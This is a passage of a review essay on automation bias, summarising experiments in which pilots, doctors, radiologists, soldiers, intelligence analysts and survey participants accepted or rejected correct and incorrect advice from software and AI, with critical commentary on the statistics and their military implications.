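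A pilot with a status display still has to work out how to respond to the condition it reports, and while doing so he may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies. A pilot given a command can skip that step. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment compared how well pilots flew, not how they thought. The groups were also small, at nine pilots each, even with 20 approaches per pilot.

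Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That conclusion holds if both displays are equally useful when right. If a command is more useful when right, perhaps because it saves time, an imperfect command display could still be the better choice. Suppose that, compared with a status report, a wrong command does ten times as much extra harm as a right one does extra good. The command display would then be better on average if it was right more than about 91% of the time. A designer would need to know how reliable the system is and how much harm a wrong command does relative to the benefit of a right one. For a weapon that might fire on a friendly aircraft, that ratio could be far more than ten to one.

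Other experiments also suggest that more help from a machine has both benefits and drawbacks. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does and how far it moves from gathering information towards taking action. In air defence, highlighting an aircraft on the radar would be a low degree of automation. Labelling the aircraft hostile would be a higher degree, recommending that the officer engage it would be higher still, and firing without waiting for the officer would be the highest.

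As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lighter workload, though the effect on workload was less consistent. But they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely when machines went from interpreting information to recommending or choosing an action, which agrees with the icing experiment. The analysis summarised the results by their statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

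The line between interpreting and recommending may be less clear in military software than in a cockpit. The label "hostile" alone is formally a status report, but an officer whose rules require him to fire on hostile aircraft may treat it as a command. Removing the word "engage" from his screen might then change very little.

Recent research has paid more attention to other workplaces. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and described over-reliance as a critical problem in healthcare, law and public administration, but noted that research on modern AI-driven workplaces was still limited. People in many of these settings have a harder task than Skitka's students, most of whom followed wrong instructions even though they could compare every instruction with a gauge or map they knew to be right. A doctor reading a scan,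 or an officer with an ambiguous radar track, often has nothing that reliable to check against.

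## Studies of doctors who use diagnostic software

Much of the evidence on how trained professionals use machine advice comes from medicine, partly because researchers can often find out the correct diagnosis. For example, a biopsy shows whether a shadow on a breast X-ray was cancer. Researchers can therefore take old cases with known outcomes, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how many doctors accept it. They can also show a doctor the same images with and without the software, with enough time in between for the doctor to forget them, so that differences in skill between doctors do not distort the comparison.

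Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed the early research. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), lists 74 relevant studies, of which 30 came from health care, 26 from aviation and only three from the military.

### Wrong advice on paper cases

Four of the health-care experiments were similar enough for Goddard to combine. In three, clinicians received electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders for children, which came either from a computer or in handwriting. Participants with the faulty computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for participants without it. Goddard estimated from the combined results that faulty output raised the risk of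 a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

People often got these hard cases wrong unaided, and they made about 12 more mistakes per 100 cases with the software. The nurses' experiment isn't very comparable to the others, because a printed order that contains a mistake isn't quite a recommendation.

Wrong readings changed treatment as well as diagnosis. In one of the electrocardiogram experiments, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw the tracing alone. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%.

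Other early studies recorded doctors' answers before and after they consulted a computer. Doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases. In the study that found 6%, they also changed a wrong answer to a right one in 12% of cases, so they gave more right answers overall.

Goddard then ran a similar experiment with 26 general practitioners in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each prescribed for 20 invented patients, then saw the software's advice and could revise the prescription. The advice was right 70% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, because they changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2%.

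The 5.2% figure understates how readily the doctors gave up right answers for wrong ones, because it is a share of all 520 cases. A doctor could make that change only if the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong in 156 cases, and since Goddard assigned it at random, the doctors' first answers were probably right in about 79 of those. They abandoned about 27 of the 79, or 34%. Similarly, they had about 181 chances to replace a wrong answer with right advice and took about 68 of them, or 38%. If all these changes followed the advice, the doctors accepted good advice hardly more often than bad, and they improved mainly because most of the advice was good. The two percentages are rough, since there were only 27 harmful changes, but they suggest that the doctors could not tell when the software was wrong.

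Less experienced doctors changed their answers more often, though they did not make significantly more harmful changes. Goddard also planned to test the effect of time pressure, which would have been useful for understanding military decisions, but too few doctors responded.

These doctors had only one task, so divided attention, which Parasuraman and Manzey stress, probably does not explain their errors. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined this point across 40 studies, six of them in health care. They rated each task by how hard it was to check the machine's output. Contrary to the usual view among specialists in aviation and industrial automation, they found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, where checking was difficult. They concluded that the mental load of the decision matters, whether or not the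 person is doing several tasks at once. This helps explain why a doctor with one task might follow a machine as readily as a busy pilot, although the evidence is patchy because few of the 40 studies reported a statistical test against a control group.

### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for the patient. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen every suggestion. The product's interface could also display a heatmap over each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

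The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right (28 cases) | Suggestion wrong (12 cases) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and failed to correct at least three quarters of the wrong ones. They overruled the machine quite often, but mostly when it was right. The very experienced group, which had only five radiologists, did only slightly better than copying. Its members averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias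 May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Inexperienced readers were especially easy to mislead when the suggestion made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was. That error leads to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers, so they may have deferred partly out of caution, as Skitka's students may have done with the nuclear reactor.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly by themselves, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those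 of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of the damage in routine screening.

An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez also reviews did include unaided reading. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The missed cancers were omission errors, and the eye movements suggest that they came at least partly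 from a failure to look. However, the experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

Doctors may defer to a colleague as much as to software. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, incorrect advice impaired doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. People had written all of the advice, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) points out, so only the label differed. A hospital that replaced its software with a second doctor might get many of the same mistakes if the first doctor saw the second's opinion before forming his own.

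### Radiologists who discounted the AI

An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) seems to contradict all this. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, professional radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did no better on average than without them. They gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

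The radiologists discounted the AI's evidence steeply. At the power of 0.26 quoted earlier, they would have treated AI evidence that favoured disease by 9 to 1 as favouring it by only about 1.8 to 1. Starting from even odds, they would have put the chance of disease at 64% instead of 90%. Some discount is reasonable when the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same image, because their evidence overlaps, but radiologists who ignored the overlap did not have that reason to discount the AI.

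Agarwal's and Dratsch's findings differ partly because their experiments measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, while Agarwal's group tested whether the predictions helped across all cases. A radiologist who moves only part of the way towards every recommendation could miss much of the benefit of the right ones and still be misled by the wrong ones.

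The form of the advice also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished rating they could accept as it was, whereas Agarwal's saw a probability they still had to combine with their own reading. Sarter and Schroeder found a similar contrast among pilots, whose performance suffered more from a wrong command than from a wrong status report. Dratsch's software had also begun with ten correct answers in a row. Finding out which of these differences matters would require giving the same radiologists the same advice in both forms, with and without the initial run of correct answers.

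### Advice from language models

A language model can produce a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. Goh and colleagues tested whether this helps doctors by randomly assigning 50 American doctors to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or together with GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

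GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have since replaced it, but the result is still useful evidence about the doctors. They gained little or nothing from access to a model that performed far better than they did. The researchers suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

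A later randomised trial studied 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received a language model's suggestions unmodified, while the other received suggestions with serious errors deliberately added in three of six cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately, so the training did not fully protect them. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

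Sánchez offers a hypothesis that fits both trials. When software marks a spot on an image, a doctor can easily check it by looking there. When a language model proposes a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one. Doctors who cannot tell the model's good advice from its bad advice can only decide how far to trust it in general. Those who trust it little waste its good advice, as Goh's doctors may have done, and those who trust it a lot accept its errors. The hypothesis also agrees with Lyell and Coiera's finding about tasks that are hard to check.

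Doctors do catch wrong advice in some settings. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians identified and ignored an AI's incorrect recommendations. In most cases they prescribed much the same with the AI as without it. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, a trade-press report on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that they had their usual resources available, which they could have used to check the AI's advice. Half the participants denied that the AI had changed their decisions, although overall it had made them less likely to switch a patient's antibiotic treatment. Their accounts of their own reasoning were unreliable, as were those of the pilots who remembered signs of fire that were never there.

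### Software in routine use

Trials with real patients better show the balance between help and harm, because the software makes mistakes at its natural rate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two human readers. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced with AI support and 1.76 without it. The rate should have been higher with AI support if readers had been overlooking cancers that the AI failed to flag.

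This result is compatible with the planted-error experiments. Radiologists may accept most of a machine's mistakes and still benefit from it if the mistakes are rare enough.

Reliance is harder to judge in ordinary practice, where no experimenter has set the answers in advance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned where it was strong, or they may have stopped checking its results, and the paper treats both as possible. The radiologists accepted the AI's result more readily when it found no clot than when it found one. But when they overruled a negative result and diagnosed a clot, follow-up scans were more likely to confirm their judgment than when they rejected a positive one. They may therefore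 have been too willing to accept negative results, although only some patients had follow-up scans.

Routine use of diagnostic software may also affect how well doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

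An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively when there is no marker. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in season or patients could have caused some of the drop. For example, if doctors began to reserve the AI for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. If the effect is real, it weakens the case for keeping a person as a safeguard, because a doctor who has become worse at finding growths is less able to notice what the machine has missed.

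### From radiology to targeting

Imagery analysts, like radiologists, are trained to find small signs in ambiguous images, have many images to get through, and have no reliable gauge to check their judgments against. It is therefore reasonable to expect experienced analysts to accept some wrong labels they would have rejected unaided. They may also undervalue good advice when it comes as a probability. The percentages from the studies of doctors will not apply to analysts, because those figures depend on how often the software errs and how hard the images are.

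Goddard describes a 2001 study of image-reading software that found no automation bias, mostly because the software's false alarms looked different from human mistakes, so observers could easily dismiss them. Doctors sometimes have this protection, but military analysts lose it when an enemy deliberately deceives them by building decoys or hiding weapons in ordinary buildings. A good decoy is designed to fool people. If it also fools the software, an analyst who carefully checks the image will see what seems to be confirmation.

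Doctors and officers may also expect blame for different mistakes. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. An armed force might punish only one of those mistakes.

The other large difference is feedback. A hospital can learn from a biopsy or from the patient's return, while an intelligence agency may never discover what was in a building it helped to destroy. Even with good records, people can take a long time to notice that a system performs badly. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time and could not work out those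 rates from individual cases.

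## Laboratory tasks modelled on military operations and intelligence analysis

Laboratory tasks modelled on military work resemble a targeting team's decisions more closely than tasks in medicine or aviation do, and the experimenter can control the machine's errors, as in a flight simulator. But many participants were again students with little at stake.

### Listing the options and ranking them

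In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task. Some received status information about each target, and others received a recommendation about what it was. Both kinds of help were sometimes wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information. Sarter and Schroeder later found the same contrast among pilots dealing with ice.

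Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the contrast in a task closer to the work of a command post, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. Researchers call this a "sensor-to-shooter" task because it covers the steps between detecting a target and firing on it. The software gave one of four kinds of help:

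| Kind of help | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information only | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts |
| Low decision automation | All the pairings in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The software was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When it was right, participants chose more accurately, and more specific recommendations helped more. Correct recommendations also sped up their decisions. But when the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation. Plain information did not cause such a fall at 80% reliability, although Rovira and colleagues found that it did reduce accuracy at 60%.

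The ranked list left every option on the screen, including the right one, yet wrong rankings still misled people badly. A targeting team that works through a list sorted by a machine's score is therefore receiving recommendations, even if the screen doesn't label them that way.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that a person given only information still has to work out how good each option is, and so keeps looking at the underlying data. A ranking does that work for him and may hide the data. He may also stop thinking of options the software did not propose. If hidden data are the problem, the designer can display them beside the ranking, but that won't help an operator who has stopped looking for alternatives.

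Some evidence supports showing operators more of the data. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* examined a tool for reassigning surveillance aircraft and other sensors at short notice. The tool displayed facts about the mission alongside its advice, so that operators could judge whether the algorithm was working from suitable data. Displaying these facts reduced the harm from imperfect advice.

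Wrong recommendations did more damage at 80% reliability than at 60%, as the theories of why people stop checking would predict. The more reliable machine can still be safer, because it makes fewer wrong recommendations. Suppose people follow 70% of the wrong recommendations from a machine that errs 20 times in 100, but only 40% of those from a machine that errs 40 times in 100. Out of every 100 recommendations, they will follow 14 wrong ones from the first machine and 16 from the second. They will probably also reject more good advice from the second.

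Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers should keep the automation of decisions at a "moderate level" unless they can guarantee perfect reliability. Yet in the experiment they cite, even the lowest level of decision automation made performance much worse when the automation was wrong. The results better support a stricter rule, that software which may be wrong should not rank the options at all. That rule would sacrifice speed, which is much of the reason for buying the software.

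At least one weapon in service uses the arrangement that proved risky in the experiment. THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, has a relatively high level of automation in selecting decisions but leaves a person in control of carrying them out. That person could in principle stop a mistaken engagement, but participants in the experiment also had the final choice and still followed bad advice.

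### Students who preferred their own judgement

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students from Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at photographs of terrain, each for less than a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was hidden there. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. When the students chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's, they tended to choose their own, even when the aid's were better.

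Students in these experiments rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but they were more likely to neglect good advice from a machine than from a person. The researchers proposed that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they take an error that would seem ordinary in a colleague as a sign that the machine is broken. Dietvorst and colleagues' later work on algorithm aversion rests on a similar idea.

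Dzindolet and colleagues examined the loss of trust more closely in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), using the same kind of photographs. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and made students rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. An army that explained its software's mistakes could therefore stop soldiers from neglecting the software but also lead them to rely on it too much.

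The results of the two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. After seeing the machine's errors, the students set a general policy towards it by choosing whose answers would determine their reward. Rovira's participants made decisions one at a time, each with a recommendation. A person can believe that he is better than the machine and still accept its next suggestion because it is already in front of him. For the same reason, an officer who tells an interviewer that he distrusts his software may still approve most of what it proposes.

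People's trust in an aid depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. An aid that looks for enemies can give a false alarm, reporting an enemy who isn't there, or a miss, failing to report one who is. In a single-process theory, any error lowers a person's trust in everything the aid does. In a multiple-process theory, false alarms mainly lower trust in the aid's alarms, and misses mainly affect whether people trust its silence. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) tested four models using a task similar to a drone operator's. Participants received the aid's recommendation, then viewed an image and decided whether it contained an enemy target. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the type of error it made, and concluded that only a multiple-process theory explained the participants' behaviour.

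If they are right, "trust in the machine" is too coarse a measure. Tuning a detector to miss almost nothing makes it give more false alarms, and its users may learn to ignore the alarms but rely heavily on the detector when it gives none. A survey of how much they trust the detector could produce a middling score that describes neither habit.

### A rifle aid of known reliability

People in these tasks had to guess how reliable their aid was, or learn it from experience. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested whether telling participants the aid's reliability would help. The simulated aid imitated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to the person the soldier is aiming at. A transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but a person who sends no reply may be an enemy, a civilian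 or a friend whose transponder has failed.

Suppose a soldier will meet 100 enemies and 100 friends, and no civilians. If 50 of the friends have faulty transponders, 150 people will give no reply, and 67% of them will be enemies. If only 25 transponders are faulty, the proportion rises to 80%. The soldier should then demand less evidence from his own eyes before firing, and signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, gives the amount. He should fire when what he sees is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by at least this factor:

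$$\text{threshold}=\frac{P(\text{friend}\mid\text{no reply})}{P(\text{enemy}\mid\text{no reply})}\times\frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 5 when 67% of the silent figures are enemies and 2.5 when 80% are. A soldier who fires on weaker evidence overestimates what the missing reply proves, and one who waits for much stronger evidence makes too little use of the aid.

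Wang and colleagues used this method to measure reliance. They used each participant's hits (enemies engaged) and false alarms (friends engaged) to calculate *sensitivity*, the ability to tell enemies from friends, and *response bias*, the readiness to fire. They could then compare each participant's response bias with the ideal.

The experiment had 24 participants, and the researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately as reliability changed, while the others had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely correlated. Correcting someone's estimate of a machine's reliability may therefore leave their behaviour largely unchanged, as the results from Skitka's students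 also suggest, although giving participants the figure did help in this experiment.

But the figure was accurate throughout each condition. In the field, the probability that a missing reply indicates an enemy changes from street to street. In a village full of civilians without transponders, perhaps one in 20 people who send no reply is an enemy, and a soldier who remembers "80%" from training would be dangerously wrong. He needs to know how many friends and civilians are nearby, which the manufacturer cannot tell him.

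Expectations can also change a soldier's readiness to fire when he has no decision aid. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin (2008) sent 28 Canadian reservists on patrol through a simulated village, after a briefing that did or did not mention a general threat. Each reservist met 48 figures in four blocks and decided whether to engage each one. Those warned of a threat reported more enemies but were not significantly better at finding real ones, and they misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, a difference of borderline statistical significance. If a military unit receives new software and a warning of attack in the same week, either could explain a rise in mistaken shootings.

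In a later experiment with the rifle aid, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson varied how the display presented the aid's reliability. Participants told enemies from friends better when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability and the identification appeared together instead of in separate places. One likely reason is that a soldier who reads the identification on a combined display also sees how reliable it is.

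The Canadian defence research agency behind these experiments wanted to repeat them in a field exercise but gave up, because exercise organisers have training goals to meet and are reluctant to change their plans for a controlled comparison. At one exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets, took part as staff rather than players, so they provided no data. Such obstacles are partly why so much of the evidence on soldiers and machines comes from experiments on desktop computers.

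### Short of time

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) considered military tasks that allow little time to check a machine's recommendation, such as redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight when a more urgent target appears. She argued that time pressure makes automation bias worse, so she advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

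Suppose an operator must assign missiles to four new targets. The software's choice is wrong one time in five, and a full check takes 45 seconds and catches 80% of the errors. With three minutes, he can check all four choices and will accept an average of 0.16 wrong ones. With two minutes, he can complete only two checks and will accept an average of 0.48. He would look three times as biased with less time, although his opinion of the software had not changed. Under the strict definition of automation bias, the extra errors might not count as bias, since he did not have time to reach the contrary evidence.

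Time pressure could also make people less likely to follow a machine's advice. People in a hurry sometimes stick to a familiar way of solving a problem even when a better one is available, and for an experienced officer the familiar way may be to rely on his own observations. People probably won't use advice that takes longer to read than the decision takes to make. An experiment can separate these effects only by giving people the same advice with different amounts of time. If every participant has the same time limit, the errors could come from the time limit, the advice or both.

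How hard it is to check a recommendation also depends on what the operator can check it against. Rovira's participants had a map, while the students looking for camouflaged soldiers had only their memory of a photograph they could no longer see, so more time could not have helped them check.

### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts usually have more time to decide than air-defence officers, but their evidence is often vaguer. Few experiments measure how often working analysts accept a machine's wrong answers, partly because their work is secret. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) interviewed people who work in intelligence about incidents in which an AI tool had gained or lost their trust.

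Interviewees most often mentioned the tool's performance and how understandable its output was, and most incidents involved more than one factor. Trust also depended partly on who had built the tool, who else used its results, and whether analysts had helped develop it. Laboratory studies can easily miss this because each participant works alone with a program written by a stranger. But the interviews recorded only what people remembered, and an analyst may recall being persuaded by a clear explanation when the real cause was a colleague's approval.

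Machine output often reaches a decision-maker through an analyst's report, so the report's wording matters. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who read them as words. This result ran against a common fear that numbers would create false certainty and encourage people to act. The fear had some basis, since using numbers increased overconfidence when the professionals made their own estimates, especially among the least accurate. The experiments involved no machine, so applying these findings to numbers from software is an inference.

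Converting a machine's number into words discards information. Under the US intelligence community's analytic standards, "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 80%. Classifier scores of 57% and 79% would both become "likely", although the odds are 1.3 to 1 and 3.8 to 1. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Analysts use it for the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, whereas engineers often use it for the probability that a label is right. A report that a vehicle is a missile launcher "with high confidence" could mean that several good sources agree, or only that one program gave one blurred image a high score.

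Displaying a confidence rating for each piece of advice does not reliably improve decisions. In one experiment, people became more sceptical when the rating was low. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer, with no overall gain. Scepticism helps only if the person can do better alone. An analyst who is right half the time unaided loses accuracy by rejecting low-confidence advice that is right 60% of the time. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that training people's trust directly, by giving them feedback on how well it matched the system, did not make them use the system's advice more accurately, although making the basis of the advice more visible did help.

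A score that was accurate in testing can also mislead in use, because the chance that a label is correct, like the chance that an alarm is real, depends on how common the target is. Suppose engineers test a classifier on images, half of which contain a missile launcher, and find that labels with a score of 90% are right nine times in ten. In a region where only one image in 100 contains a launcher, an analyst who accepted every such label would be wrong 11 times in 12.

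## Aircraft identification experiments with the public and with cadets

Most of the laboratory experiments on military tasks tested fewer than a hundred people, too few to show whether people who know a lot about AI use its advice differently from people who know little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults by building a short aircraft identification task into a survey. They ran the survey in 2022 and published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. In 2025 they and a colleague gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers.

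### The task

Participants first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They then had five practice rounds with a clear picture, no time limit and immediate feedback. Next, they tried to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the easier rounds participants could still work out the right answer from what they saw, but in the harder rounds one of the three features could be missing.

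After most answers, participants read a recommendation from a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing and training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. For example, a participant who had called an aircraft friendly might read that an AI still in testing had identified it as an enemy. Participants then saw their first answer again and gave a final one. In about one round in nine, they read instead that their team could not reach them, and they could not revise their answer.

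The researchers used the same wording for the AI's advice and the analyst's, so any difference in how people responded must come from the label or from chance. But people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers, so the experiment did not measure how many would have changed them just by reconsidering.

The advice was also right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. They did not know this, and the description of the aid as well tested gave them good reason to expect better. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a machine's reputation and cannot show whether they would adjust to its actual accuracy.

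### A curve in the public's reliance on AI

The participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia, about 1,000 from each. The samples represented the whole adult population except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer half the time, so if participants switched only when contradicted, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

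Many participants were probably guessing, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, and guessing would give 50%. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The perfect scorers switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing, while the weakest participants switched about equally often in both cases.

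People switched their answers more often for a well-tested human analyst than for a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst at the same stage, because they expect the analyst to make human mistakes.

The main purpose of the survey was to see how reliance varied with people's background in AI. The researchers combined three scores into an index of this background from 0 to 1. Experience with programming and AI applications counted for two fifths of the index, familiarity with AI (from the news, acquaintances, study or work) for another two fifths, and knowledge for one fifth. Two quiz questions measured knowledge, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both fully correctly.

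The researchers then fitted an equation that allows reliance to rise and later fall as background increases:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c+1.289\,b-1.547\,b^2$$

Here *p* is the probability that a person switches after AI advice, *b* is the person's score on the index, and *c* is everything else in the model, such as age, education and the difficulty of the round. The squared term is negative and eventually outweighs the linear term, so the curve rises and then falls. With everything else held at its average, the predicted switching rate was 20% at the lowest level of AI background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest level.

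Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much because they don't know its limits, and those who know a lot can judge when to follow it and when to check it.

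This interpretation is questionable because half of the advice was right, so switching is not in itself a bias. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. The researchers also did not measure whether people in the middle of the curve overestimated their knowledge of AI, which the Dunning-Kruger effect would require.

The paper's appendix does include some evidence about accuracy. Among participants who scored below 60% in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This may mean that people who knew more about AI were better at spotting its mistakes. But these participants had done worst in practice, and if a person's first answers are mostly wrong, most of their switches will be corrections even if they switch at random.

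The downward part of the curve also rests on few people. The equation puts the peak probability of switching at an index score of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more background went with more switching. The equation gives 16% only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9, where it gives about 19%, close to the 20% at the bottom of the index. The raw averages, without the other variables in the model, peaked earlier, near the average score of 0.22, so the equation alone did not create the fall. The survey still suggests that people with some background rely on AI more than either complete beginners or experts do, but the evidence is weaker for the comparison with experts.

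The survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned, so it does not show that a short course on AI would make soldiers trust machines too much. People in the middle of the index may differ from those at the bottom in other ways, such as how much they enjoy new technology.

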